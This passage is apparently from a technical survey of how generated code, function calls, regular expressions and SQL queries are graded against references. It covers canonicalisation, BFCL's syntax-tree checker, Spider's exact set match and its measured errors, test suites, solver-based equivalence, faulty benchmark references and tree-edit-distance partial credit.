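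Floating-point numbers cause subtler errors. Swapping the two operands of a single addition is safe, but reordering a longer sum can change the result. `1e16 - 1e16 + 1` gives 1, but `1e16 + 1 - 1e16` gives 0 because floating-point numbers just above 10¹⁶ are two apart, so the 1 is lost to rounding. Replacing a loop with Python's built-in `sum` can also change the result. Since version 3.12, `sum` has added floating-point numbers more accurately, so `sum([0.1] * 10)` gives 1.0, while a loop that adds 0.1 ten times gives 0.9999999999999999.

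Rules for loops can go wrong too. TipsC rewrites a C `for` loop by moving its increment to the end of the loop's body. Consider this loop, which adds up the numbers in a list and skips the negative ones:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    s += a[i];
}
```

After the rewrite, it has the same form as this one:

```c
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    s += a[i];
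    i++;
}
```

In the second version, `continue` skips `i++`, so the program loops forever at the first negative number. An evaluator who used this rule for exact matching would still accept this program.

Each of these rules is safe under some condition. For example, a canonicaliser can safely sort the operands of `+` if both are variables holding integers, but in Python it often can't determine this because programs don't have to declare types.

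### Soundness and completeness

A canonicalisation is *sound* if programs with the same canonical form always behave the same way, and *complete* if programs that behave the same way always have the same canonical form. Unsound rules produce false positives, and incomplete rules produce false negatives. Text exact match is sound but very incomplete. A rule that reduced every program to an empty file would be complete but useless, because all programs would match.

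No algorithm for general programs can be both, because comparing canonical forms would then decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which is undecidable. The gap shows up in very simple code:

```python
def positives(xs):
    return [x for x in xs if x > 0]
```

This function returns the same list as the two loops above. Its tree contains a list comprehension where theirs contain an assignment, a loop and a method call, so renaming cannot make the trees match. A rule could turn such loops into comprehensions, but `list(filter(lambda x: x > 0, xs))` would need another rule. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) observes that the number of superficial changes to an algorithm is usually infinite, even when the number of meaningful ones is small.

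Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Failed Rollouts Still Teach* how much this matters for real model output. They trained models to repair faulty Python functions. For each function, they built a bank of correct programs containing a reference solution and any of 16 model samples that passed the tests. Their canonicaliser strips comments and formatting and renames local variables. They report how many repairs passed the tests and how many of those differed, after canonicalisation, from every program in the bank.

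| Model, trained without the bank | Correct repairs | Correct and unlike every program in the bank | Share of correct repairs without a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.6% | 15.2% | 97% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 26.2% | 24.8% | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.7% | 34.6% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7% | 41.7% | 95% |

Structural exact match would therefore have rejected about nine in ten correct repairs, even with several references per function. The rate is probably lower for an ordinary benchmark. The researchers created the bugs by damaging working functions and left the originals out of the bank, although restoring the original is often the easiest repair. They also chose functions that the models found hard. But even models trained to imitate programs from the bank produced correct repairs that matched nothing in it 62% to 74% of the time.

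Using only sound rules therefore seems best for grading programs, even though such rules are incomplete. A match is then good evidence that the candidate is as correct as the reference. A failed match gives very little information about correctness, so the evaluator needs to run tests in those cases.

### The Berkeley check for function calls

Many AI systems act through *function calls*. A developer gives the model descriptions of the available functions, and the model outputs a function's name and arguments, such as `get_weather(city="Paris")`. A call like this has no loops or local variables, so comparing two calls avoids most of the problems of comparing programs.

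*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that checks function calls by their syntax trees, without running the functions, so it can scale to thousands of them. It grew out of *Gorilla* (2023), a paper on calls that load machine-learning models. Those calls are hard to check with tests, because over 40 different models can classify an image and a test cannot easily show whether a call loads the equivalent of the reference model. *Gorilla* instead compared the function and selected arguments with a database of known calls. In `torch.hub.load('pytorch/vision', 'densenet121', pretrained=True)`, it checked the first two arguments and ignored `pretrained` because that argument is optional. A call that omits `pretrained` therefore passes, but so does one with `pretrained=False`, which loads an untrained network that cannot classify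 anything.

BFCL's check is stricter. *APIGen* (2024) lists its main requirements as the correct function name, the required parameters and appropriate types. The reference also has a list of accepted values for each parameter. For a request to work out the sales tax on a purchase in Chicago, it might look like this:

```json
{"calculate_sales_tax": {
  "purchase_amount": [30.45],
  "city": ["Chicago", "CHI"],
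  "state": ["Illinois", "IL"]}}
```

A call passes if each of its values is on the corresponding list, so this reference accepts four different calls. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) also requires arguments that are themselves lists to have their items in the reference's order, and it fails the whole answer if a task needs several calls and one is wrong.

The lists of accepted values do the work that canonicalisation rules do elsewhere, and somebody has to write them for every task. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, found out how much depends on them when they applied BFCL's checker to other datasets. They wanted to label calls from several models as right or wrong and could not run them, since many of the functions were private services. They studied the calls that the checker rejected and found several kinds of false negative:

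| Model's argument | Reference | Why the checker fails it |
|---|---|---|
| `keywords=["haunted house", "mystery"]` | The same two keywords in the other order | It compares lists in order |
| `limit=50` | `limit=50, page=0` | It requires `page`, although the function's description gives 0 as the default |
| `date="15 June"` | `date="15th June"` | It compares the strings almost literally |
| An object with nested fields | An identical object | It has no entry for the type `object` and stops with an error |
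| A list of lists | An identical list of lists | It reads the outer list as a set of alternative answers |

Agarwal and colleagues wrote a revised checker that fixes these cases, then scored the same outputs from OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat with both versions.

| Dataset | Entries | BFCL's checker | Revised checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn tasks | 2,351 | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Hermes | 8,940 | 59.7% | 86.5% |
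| Glaive | 83,814 | 44.0% | 88.5% |
| xLAM-60K | 60,000 | 17.4% | 82.3% |
| ConFETTI | 506 | 0% | 53.2% |

On BFCL's own tasks, the two checkers disagree on only 73 entries, or 3%. The revised checker accepts 67 answers that the original rejects, and rejects six that the original accepts. Those 67 are nearly a fifth of the answers that BFCL marked wrong, so the difference could matter when two good models have close scores. When people reuse a checker without adapting it, as with the other datasets, a score of zero for a strong model almost certainly reflects the checker rather than the model.

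The revised rules could also accept wrong calls. The new checker ignores the order of simple lists, which is right for search keywords but wrong for the stops on a route. It treats `1990-05-15T00:00:00` and `1990-05-15T00:00:00Z` as the same time. The Z means UTC, so ignoring it is harmless for a date of birth but could accept a meeting at the wrong hour. For multi-word strings, the checker falls back on a small language model and accepts any pair above a similarity threshold, so two addresses that differ only in the house number might well pass. The researchers reviewed random entries by hand, but the six "false positives" they count for BFCL are only disagreements with their own checker, and this count doesn't measure how often the revised version accepts a wrong call.

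### Agreement with execution and with people

A call can match the reference and still fail when run, or differ from it and work. Early versions of BFCL also ran some of the calls, but on separate tasks, so the published match and execution scores can be compared only at the level of whole models. *Hephaestus* (2025) reports both scores for a range of models on the second version of BFCL.

| Model | Syntax-tree score | Execution score |
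|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 60.5 | 68.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 57.9 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9 | 0.4 |

These six models rank in the same order on both scores. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the models range from nearly perfect to nearly useless. The scores differ by up to eight points in either direction, which may be due to the tasks as much as the method.

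The difference is clearer in tasks with several steps. BFCL simulates the environments for these tasks, such as a file system or a trading account, so Agarwal and colleagues could run the calls and compare the final state with the one the reference calls produce. Depending on the model, 12% to 45% of correct turns included at least one failed call from which the model recovered. A comparison with the reference calls would normally reject these turns. The higher percentages may be inflated because the setup required a tool call in every request, and seven of the eight models kept making calls until they reached the limit. The eighth, Kimi-K2.5, usually stopped by itself, and 17.5% of its correct turns included a failed call.

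Comparing the final state also has problems. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 200 BFCL tasks attempted by one model, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 40 of them. The tasks mix syntax-tree checks with state checks, but the errors described in detail come from the state checks, which failed some attempts over a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The 20% error rate therefore does not measure the syntax-tree check alone, which may be much more accurate. The researchers also had a reason to look for faults, since the same paper introduces a competing benchmark. *Forethought* (2026) describes a review of BFCL failures that also took three annotators about 89 hours, and may be the same one. It does not claim that the annotators were independent of the system under development.

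Version 4, the current version of the benchmark, relies much less on syntax trees than the first. According to Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the project's package page, later versions added conversations with several turns, then web search and memory. EvalScope's *bfcl_v4*, the documentation for a tool that runs the benchmark, gives the weights in the overall score: 40% for web search and memory tasks, 30% for conversations, 10% for recognising when no function fits, and 20% for the single-turn tasks scored by the syntax-tree check. A model's overall rank on BFCL is therefore a poor guide to how it did on that check. The task categories no longer include single calls scored by running them, so the official results can't be used to test whether the two methods agree for current models.

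### Why regular expressions have a complete canonical form

A regular expression describes a set of strings. In the basic notation, `ab` means an a followed by a b, `a|b` means either one, and `*` means any number of repetitions of what precedes it, including none. Different expressions can describe the same set, as `a(ba)*` and `(ab)*a` do: both match a, aba, ababa and so on.

A program can prove this by converting each expression into a *deterministic finite automaton*. This is a machine with a limited number of states that reads a string one character at a time. Its current state and the next character determine its next state, and the string matches if the machine finishes in an accepting state. Standard algorithms convert any basic regular expression into such a machine. The canonical form takes three more steps:

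1. Remove every state that the machine cannot reach from the start.
2. Merge any two states that accept exactly the same continuations.
3. Number the remaining states in the order in which a search from the start finds them, trying characters alphabetically.

For `a(ba)*`, a direct conversion gives five states: the start, one after the first a, one after a b, one after a later a, and a dead state for strings that can no longer match. From the start, the only continuations that lead to a match are a, aba, ababa and so on. The same is true after a b, so those two states merge. The two states after an a merge as well, since in both the string already matches and any continuation has to begin with b. Three states remain:

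| State | Next state on a | Next state on b | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start, or after a b) | 2 | 3 | No |
| 2 (after an a) | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 (dead) | 3 | 3 | No |

Converting `(ab)*a` gives four states: the start, one after an `a`, one after a `b`, and a dead state. The start again merges with the state after a `b`, which gives the same table.

This always works, because each state of the smallest machine corresponds to one set of continuations that would complete a match. Those sets depend only on which strings the expression matches, so equivalent expressions lead to the same smallest machine, apart from the names of its states, and the numbering removes that difference. The comparison is sound and complete.

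*Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (Locascio, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2016) used automaton equivalence to grade Deep-Regex, a neural network that turned English descriptions into regular expressions. Deep-Regex scored 58.2% on the paper's new dataset, NL-RX-Turk, and 65.6% on KB13, an older and smaller one. *InfeRE* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reran the published code and also counted exact string matches.

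| Dataset | Test expressions | Automaton match | String match | Correct answers that string match rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL-RX-Turk | 2,500 | 60.3% | 40.7% | 33% |
| KB13 | 206 | 66.5% | 55.8% | 16% |

The last column is an exact false-negative rate, measured against equivalence with the reference, because the automaton comparison makes no errors here. String match probably does better on KB13 because the dataset is repetitive. Locascio and colleagues found that only 45% of its expressions were unique, so a model could often reproduce the reference by copying it from the training data.

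String match can also rank the less accurate system higher. Zhang and colleagues tested their model with and without a voting step, which generates many expressions, groups the equivalent ones and returns a random member of the largest group. On NL-RX-Turk, voting raised the automaton score from 67.8% to 69.2% but lowered the string score from 55.5% to 53.4%. Choosing at random among equivalent expressions makes the answer less likely to match the reference's wording but no less correct.

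### Limits of the automaton comparison

Even a short regular expression can have a very large smallest deterministic automaton. For example, `(a|b)*a(a|b){19}` matches strings of a's and b's whose twentieth character from the end is an a. Its automaton needs a separate state for each possible combination of the last 20 characters, which makes 2²⁰ states, or just over a million. Such expressions are rare in practice, but an evaluator should set a time limit and decide how to score the cases that exceed it.

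The comparison covers only which whole strings match, but programs often use regular expressions for more, such as *capturing* text with parentheses for later use. `(a+)(a*)` and `(a*)(a+)` both match one or more a's, but given `aaa`, the first captures `aaa` and an empty string, while the second captures `aa` and `a`, so a program that uses the captured text would behave differently. Equivalence can also depend on the software. In Python, `\d` matches digits from many writing systems by default, while `[0-9]` matches only the ten ASCII digits, so a checker that assumes ASCII text would wrongly treat them as equal.

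Many programming languages extend regular expressions with *backreferences*, which match the same text that an earlier group captured. In `(a*)b\1`, the `\1` must repeat whatever `(a*)` matched, so the expression accepts aabaa but not aaba. Checking this requires counting the a's before the b, and that count has no upper limit. A finite automaton has only finitely many states, so none can serve as the expression's canonical form. Equivalence of expressions with backreferences is undecidable in general, as it is for programs. Comparing automata still works when the captured text has a limited number of possible values. For example, `([ab])\1` matches only aa and bb, so a checker could first rewrite it as `aa|bb`.

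## Exact set match for SQL queries and its measured errors

SQL queries are easier to canonicalise than general programs because they consist of a few standard clauses, and the order of items within a clause often doesn't matter. But SQL equivalence is undecidable, so no set of rules can correctly classify every pair of queries. Spider, a collection of 10,181 English questions with reference queries for 200 databases, originally used a form of structural exact match called *exact set match* as its official metric. Researchers have measured the metric's false positives and false negatives on Spider.

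### How exact set match works

The comparison has four steps:

1. Parse the candidate and the reference.
2. Split each query into its clauses, such as `SELECT`, `FROM`, `WHERE` and `GROUP BY`.
3. Turn each clause into a set of its parts, which are columns, tables or conditions.
4. Return 1 if every clause has the same set in both queries, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the reference finds young people in California:

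```sql
SELECT name, city FROM people
WHERE age BETWEEN 18 AND 30 AND state = 'CA'
```

A model writes the same query in another order:

```sql
SELECT city, name FROM people
WHERE state = 'CA' AND age BETWEEN 18 AND 30
```

Text exact match gives 0. Set match gives 1, because both `SELECT` clauses contain the columns `name` and `city`, and both `WHERE` clauses contain the same two conditions. Another model avoids `BETWEEN`:

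```sql
SELECT name, city FROM people
WHERE age >= 18 AND age <= 30 AND state = 'CA'
```

`BETWEEN` includes both endpoints, so this query returns the same rows as the reference on every database. But its `WHERE` clause has three conditions and the reference has two, so set match gives 0.

### Test suites as a better judge

To count such errors, Zhong and colleagues needed a more reliable way to decide whether two queries are equivalent. Running both on the database that comes with the benchmark is not enough. `SELECT name FROM dogs` and `SELECT name FROM dogs WHERE age < 10` return the same names if the database happens to contain no old dogs, so a single database produces false positives. The researchers therefore built a *test suite* of several databases for each reference query:

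1. They made "neighbours" of the reference by changing one thing at a time, such as a constant, a comparison operator or a column name, or by deleting part of the query. Each reference had 94 neighbours on average.
2. They generated 1,000 random databases for each schema, the definition of a database's tables and columns. If the query mentioned the age 34, they also put in values such as 34 and 35.
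3. They went through the random databases and kept one only if it gave different results for the reference and a neighbour that no earlier database had separated from it.
4. A candidate passes if it returns the same result as the reference on every database they kept.

This left an average of 42 databases per query. Running all the reference queries on them takes 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases.

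When a test suite rejects a query, the query's result differs from the reference's on at least one database. Acceptance is less certain, because the two queries might differ only on a database outside the suite. Zhong and colleagues inspected 100 model-written queries that the suites accepted and set match rejected. They found all 100 equivalent to their references, so the suites' true error rate on such queries is probably below about 3%.

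They then compared the metrics on 21 systems that research teams had submitted to Spider, using the 1,034 questions of its development set. The table gives the average error rate, with the rate for the worst submission in brackets.

| Difficulty of the query | Set match: false negatives | Single database: false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.2% (7.2%) | 3.6% (6.0%) |
| Medium | 1.9% (8.0%) | 5.9% (8.2%) |
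| Hard | 4.4% (12.1%) | 8.0% (10.3%) |
| Extra hard | 3.2% (8.2%) | 11.0% (17.6%) |
| All | 2.6% (8.1%) | 6.5% (9.0%) |

The false-negative rate averaged about 2.5%, but the errors did not affect all submissions equally. Set match scored one system with 61% accuracy about eight points too low and ranked it below five less accurate systems.

The figures for set match also make the official metric look better than it is, because Zhong and colleagues first repaired a bug in its script. They measured the bug's effect on the ranking of systems with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. The official script's ranking had a tau of 0.40 with the ranking by test-suite accuracy, and the repaired script's had 0.91. The 21 systems form 210 pairs, so, ignoring ties, the official script put about 63 pairs in the wrong order and the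 repaired one about nine.

Running the queries on a single database ranked the systems even more accurately, with a tau of 0.98, or about two pairs in the wrong order. This method made more errors than set match, but it inflated every system's score by a similar amount. On the extra-hard queries, its tau fell to 0.82.

### How a strict metric came to accept wrong queries

The bug was that the script ignored join conditions, which determine how rows from different tables fit together. It therefore accepted wrong queries, which a metric that demands identical clauses should almost never do. In *ETM*, Ascoli, Kandikonda and Choi (2024) examined queries that set match accepted but that returned different results from their references, and found several more omissions.

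| What the script ignores | Two queries that it treats as equal |
|---|---|
| Constants | `WHERE age > 30` and `WHERE age > 60` |
| Join conditions | `ON t1.breed_code = t2.breed_code` and `ON t1.breed_code = t2.breed_name` |
| `DISTINCT`, except inside functions such as `COUNT` | `SELECT DISTINCT name` and `SELECT name` |
| The number after `LIMIT` | `LIMIT 1` and `LIMIT 2` |
| Parentheses around conditions | `a AND (b OR c)` and `a AND b OR c` |

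Exact set match was designed to ignore constants because a model that sees only table and column names can't know whether a database stores a nationality as "Canada" or "Canadian". The evaluation script can check constants and some uses of `DISTINCT`, but Ascoli and colleagues report that published Spider results are still computed with both checks off, although current models can handle constants. Even with both checks on, the script ignores `LIMIT` values and any `DISTINCT` outside a function.

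The script's parser also causes false negatives because it cannot read a list such as `IN (1, 2, 3)` and allows only one subquery. On BIRD, a benchmark with larger databases and more complex queries, these failures make the score almost meaningless. Five models scored between 5.7% and 9.1% on set match, although 37% to 52% of their queries returned the right result.

### The repaired metric

Enhanced Tree Matching (ETM), earlier called ESM+, compares whole syntax trees instead of sets of clauses. It checks join conditions, `DISTINCT` and the other parts that exact set match omits, which removes many false positives. To remove false negatives, it first rewrites both queries with nine simple rules, which handle differences such as capitalization and table aliases, and 26 further equivalence rules. Sixteen of the 26 apply only under a stated condition, which ETM generally checks against the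 database schema.

| First form | Second form | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| `c BETWEEN x AND y` | `c >= x AND c <= y` | None |
| `SELECT DISTINCT c` | `SELECT c` | No two rows have the same `c` |
| `COUNT(*)` | `COUNT(c)` | `c` is never null |
| `SELECT MAX(c) FROM t` | `SELECT c FROM t ORDER BY c DESC LIMIT 1` | `t` is not empty |
| A query with an unnecessary join | The same query without it | The join follows a suitable key |

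The conditions are necessary because queries that look interchangeable often differ in unusual cases. On an empty table, `MAX` returns one row containing a null, while the sorted query returns no rows. A schema can require a column to be unique or non-null, but it normally can't require a table to contain data, so this rule has to assume that the table isn't empty.

Some of the printed rules are unsound. One of them replaces the first of these queries with the second, without any condition:

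```sql
SELECT age FROM people
WHERE name IN (SELECT name FROM people WHERE age >= 34)
```

```sql
SELECT age FROM people WHERE age >= 34
```

If the table has two people called Alice, aged 40 and 20, the first query returns both ages and the second returns only 40. Another rule treats a query as equal to its union with itself, although `UNION` removes duplicate rows. Both rules would need a uniqueness condition to be safe.

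Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Ascoli and colleagues counted the errors of all three metrics for nine models, seven on Spider's evaluation set and five on BIRD's development set, with some on both. They turned on the checks for constants and `DISTINCT`. Each cell gives the range across models.

| Metric | Spider: false positives | Spider: false negatives | BIRD: false positives | BIRD: false negatives |
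|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution on one database | 10.0–23.0% | 0% | 11.1–17.9% | 0% |
| Exact set match | 2.8–6.1% | 3.2–17.5% | 1.1–1.7% | 20.7–28.9% |
| ETM | 0–0.1% | 0% | 0–0.3% | 0.8–2.7% |

The improvement is large, but the ETM figures are probably optimistic. The researchers wrote the rules after studying queries from these same models, and a new model may produce forms that no rule covers. They also count a query as wrong if it matches the reference only under an assumption that the schema does not enforce, even if the assumption holds in the actual database. This strictness may partly explain why their false-positive rates for execution are higher than those Zhong and colleagues found.

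### Why the error rate depends on the model

Set match's false-negative rate on Spider ranged from 3.2% to 17.5% across models that all answered the same questions. The rate varied with how closely each model had learned to imitate Spider's queries. Four of the models scored as follows on the development set.

| Model | How it uses Spider's training queries | Execution | Set match | ETM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
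| CodeS | Trained on them | 83.5% | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| RESDSQL with NatSQL | Trained on them | 82.8% | 80.5% | 74.9% |
| DIN-SQL, using GPT-4 | Follows prompts tailored to Spider | 81.7% | 60.1% | 64.7% |
| C3, using ChatGPT | No direct use | 79.8% | 46.9% | 59.8% |

C3 is less than four points behind CodeS by execution but more than 32 points behind by set match. ETM cuts the set-match gap roughly in half. The most useful rule for C3 and DIN-SQL equates `COUNT(*)` with `COUNT(c)`, since the GPT models tend to write `COUNT(c)`. Some of the remaining gap is real, because these models also make more assumptions that the schema does not guarantee.

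Two systems based on GPT-4 give the clearest evidence that style matters. DAIL-SQL searches Spider's training set for similar questions and puts their queries in the prompt as examples, while DIN-SQL does not. Set match wrongly rejected 3.2% of DAIL-SQL's answers on the evaluation set and 9.8% of DIN-SQL's. The systems differ in other ways too, but both use GPT-4, so a difference in ability is unlikely to explain the gap.

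A metric's false-negative rate therefore depends on how often a model writes correct answers in forms that the metric fails to recognise. The average of about 2.5% came from systems submitted by 2020, most of them presumably trained on Spider. The same script became less accurate when researchers moved to general-purpose models that had not learned the query style used in Spider.

Set match also favours models trained on Spider by accepting some incorrect queries. These models lost about three to seven points when Ascoli and colleagues replaced set match with ETM. A model loses no points under set match for writing a random join condition, so developers who tune a model to this metric have no reason to correct the mistake.

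Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, report that the best published execution accuracy on Spider rose from 53.5% to 85.3% between May 2020 and March 2023, while the best set match score rose only from 65.6% to 74.0%. Part of the difference is that execution requires correct constants, which early models often did not produce.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

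A test suite's databases are chosen before the candidate query is known, but a solver can search for a database on which that candidate and the reference return different results. *SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) does this by turning both queries into logical formulas. For example, one query might select rows with `id > 1` and another rows with `id > 2`, from a table with a single row whose `id` is an unknown number x. The first query returns the row if x is above 1 and the second if x is above 2, so the solver finds that the results differ at x = 2.

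SpotIt tries tables with one row, then two, and so on up to five. If it finds a database that should make the two queries return different results, it runs both on that database to confirm. The search took under four seconds on average when it succeeded. Larger tables revealed few further differences, since most appeared with two or three rows.

The researchers tested ten text-to-SQL systems on 1,533 BIRD questions. Their full method, which also runs the other systems' queries on each separating database, lowered measured accuracy by 10 to 14 points. The top system fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and dropped to fourth place. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, a harder successor to Spider, GPT-5's score fell from 42.2% to 36.3%. SpotIt could encode only about half of the GPT-5 queries that had passed the execution test. It leaves unsupported queries marked as correct, so the true fall may be larger.

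A search that finds no difference proves only that the queries agree on databases up to the chosen size. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) makes the same point about any check with a finite budget. *SeQLean* (Gadgil, Gupta and Nair, 2026) tries to prove equivalence for databases of every size, using Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The paper lists three earlier tools with the same aim: QED, SQLSolver and SPES. Cosette and VeriEQL, the tool SpotIt extends, work only up to a size limit. When SeQLean finds no proof, which can happen even if the queries are equivalent, it looks for a difference on small random databases and may end without an answer.

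Gadgil and colleagues also address a weakness of random databases that Zhong and colleagues had described. In a table of basketball results, the conditions `A_wins` and `scoreA > scoreB` mean the same thing to a person, but a random database may contain a team that won with the lower score. A test suite or a solver would then reject a reasonable query. SeQLean lets the user state facts about the data, such as that `total` always equals `qty * price`, and proves equivalence only for databases where they hold. Its main limitation is that it treats tables and results as sets of rows, which removes duplicates. It would therefore accept `SELECT name` in place of `SELECT DISTINCT name`, the same mistake that ETM was partly designed to fix.

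### When the reference is wrong

A stricter equivalence test may not measure a model's accuracy better, because the reference query may be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 queries from the top system that had passed BIRD's test but returned different results from the reference on some other database. The model was at fault in 26% of cases and the question was ambiguous in 10%. In most of the others, the reference was wrong. One reference was meant to exclude two codes for normal test results with the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only the first code. SpotIt marked all ten systems' queries wrong because they were not equivalent to this reference.

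On 36 questions, all ten systems passed BIRD's test but differed from the reference under SpotIt. The reference was faulty on 31 of these, and the models made genuine errors on only two. Much of the 10-to-14-point fall in accuracy therefore reflects bad references, although BIRD's databases had still failed to reveal the differences.

Earlier evidence supports this. Pourreza and Rafiei judged the reference and generated queries for 102 Spider questions on which two systems had both failed the execution test, without knowing each query's source. They accepted 67.3% of the references and 81.6% of the queries from DIN-SQL. They had developed DIN-SQL and might have recognised its style, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

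They also rewrote 206 references to handle ties differently, for example by returning every student with the top grade instead of just one. Scored against the originals, the revised set of 1,034 queries got 92.3% on execution and 81.6% on set match, so set match must have rejected about 190 of the 206 rewritten queries. Most of the questions don't specify how to handle ties, so either version is a reasonable answer, even though the two are not strictly equivalent.

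*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in a subset of BIRD and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) in a version of Spider 2.0. An AI agent flagged many of the cases, and human experts made the final decisions. The paper's broad definition of an error includes ambiguous questions, but many cases are plain mistakes. One reference query swaps latitude and longitude, and another includes kindergarten pupils in a count for grades 1 to 12.

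They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and reran 16 systems. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, and other systems moved by as many as nine places. With 100 questions, small differences between systems are mostly noise, but a 19-point rise is too large to dismiss. In five of the 12 cases where correcting only the reference query helped CHESS, the original query had left out `DISTINCT` inside a count. SFT CodeS-15B, a model trained to write SQL, lost marks on two of the same questions because it had made the same mistake as the annotators. Models can thus gain marks by copying the errors in reference queries as well as their style.

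Test suites inherit these faults. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) asked two SQL experts to judge two models' answers to questions from Spider-Realistic, a variant of Spider. The experts did not know how the test suites had scored the answers.

| Model | Wrong among answers the suite accepted | Wrong among answers the suite rejected |
|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 17.7% | 36.8% |
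| Kwai-32B | 15.1% | 36.3% |

The experts judged that nearly two thirds of the rejected answers were not wrong. This is consistent with the earlier inspection of 100 queries, which found no test-suite errors, because the two checks used different standards. Zhong and colleagues checked whether each query was equivalent to the reference, while the experts checked whether it answered the question. Liu and colleagues estimate that 17.5% of the questions have a defective reference, and many others are vague or have test databases with unrealistic data.

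### What current benchmarks use

Spider adopted test-suite accuracy as its official metric in 2020. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that two newer benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0, also check the results that queries return, and that the best published score on BIRD's test set is 81.67%. BIRD ignores row order and duplicates when it compares results, which makes its test more lenient than Spider's. Perhaps half of BIRD's questions contain errors, so a gap of a few points between two leading systems is weak evidence of which is better.

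Structural matching is still used as a secondary measure. *OptiSQL* (2026) reports a canonical exact match next to execution accuracy. Its rules cover only keyword capitalization, spacing and the order of conditions joined by `AND`, so it will reject many correct queries but should rarely accept one that is not equivalent to the reference. Structural matching is also useful when queries can't be executed. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that companies often cannot give an evaluator a copy of the database. However, real users' questions usually come without a reference query too, which rules out both execution accuracy and structural matching against a reference. SeQLean can still compare two queries that a model has written for the same question. If they are not equivalent, at least one of them is wrong or the question has more than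 one reading.

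## Structural scores that give partial credit

Structural exact match gives 0 to both a file with one wrong digit and a file of nonsense. On hard tasks, nearly every candidate scores 0. In *Automated Code generation for Information Technology Tasks in YAML*, Pujar, Buratti and colleagues (2023) trained models to write playbooks, which are lists of tasks for the server-configuration tool Ansible. One of their models matched none of 550 reference playbooks exactly, and a new version could get far more of each playbook right and still score 0.

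A partial-credit structural score would reflect that improvement. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) compares exact match with a graded score on correctly sorted lists that a program damaged. Exact match gave every damaged list 0. The graded score averaged 0.74 after one swap of neighbouring items, 0.64 after two and 0.54 after four. The drawback of a graded score is that somebody has to decide how much each kind of error should lower it.

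### Tree edit distance and TSED

*Tree edit distance* applies the idea of edit distance to parsed structures. It allows three operations: renaming a node, deleting a node (its children move up to its parent) and inserting a node (which can take over some of its new parent's children). Each operation o has a cost w(o), and the distance is the cost of the cheapest sequence that turns one tree into the other:

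$$\Delta(T_1,T_2)=\min_{\text{edit sequences}}\ \sum_i w(o_i)$$

Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, turn this into a similarity called TSED, short for Tree Similarity of Edit Distance, by dividing by the number of nodes in the larger tree:

$$\text{TSED}=\max\left\{1-\frac{\Delta(T_1,T_2)}{\max(|T_1|,|T_2|)},\ 0\right\}$$

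The floor at 0 is necessary because two trees with very different shapes can need more edits than the larger one has nodes.

To apply TSED to the Kubernetes manifests, we encode each file as a tree with one node for the whole file, one for each key, one for each list item and one for each value, including null. We sort the keys of every mapping and assign every edit operation a cost of 1. The reference tree has 18 nodes.

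Candidate B, with the wrong target port, needs one edit, renaming 8081 to 8080. Its TSED is 1 − 1/18, or 0.94. Candidate C, with the lost indentation, has 19 nodes because of the null under `selector`. The shortest repair deletes the misplaced `app` and its value `web`, renames the null to `app`, and inserts `web` below it. These four edits give a TSED of 1 − 4/19, or 0.79.

Sorting the keys affects these numbers. The usual algorithms compare trees whose children have a fixed order, so without sorting they would count the reordered keys in the correct Candidate A as edits. But sorting also moves `app` away from `selector` in Candidate C. With the keys in their written order, Candidate C needs only three edits and scores 0.84. An algorithm that ignored sibling order would avoid the problem, but Drchal notes that computing the distance for unordered trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast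 on all large inputs. JSON and YAML combine ordered lists with unordered mappings, and *JEDI* (Hütter and Augsten, 2022) defines an edit distance for this mixture.

The penalty for each edit operation is also a choice. *CodeRefine* (2024), which uses TSED to compare generated code with the original code of research papers, calls this choice pivotal to the score. Song and colleagues recommend 0.8 for an insertion and 1 for the other operations, because TSED then agreed best with GPT-4's similarity scores on Java tasks. But those scores are an unstable target. When they asked GPT-4 to score the same programs again, its scores changed by about 0.19 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also found that replacing the parser changed TSED's agreement with other metrics.

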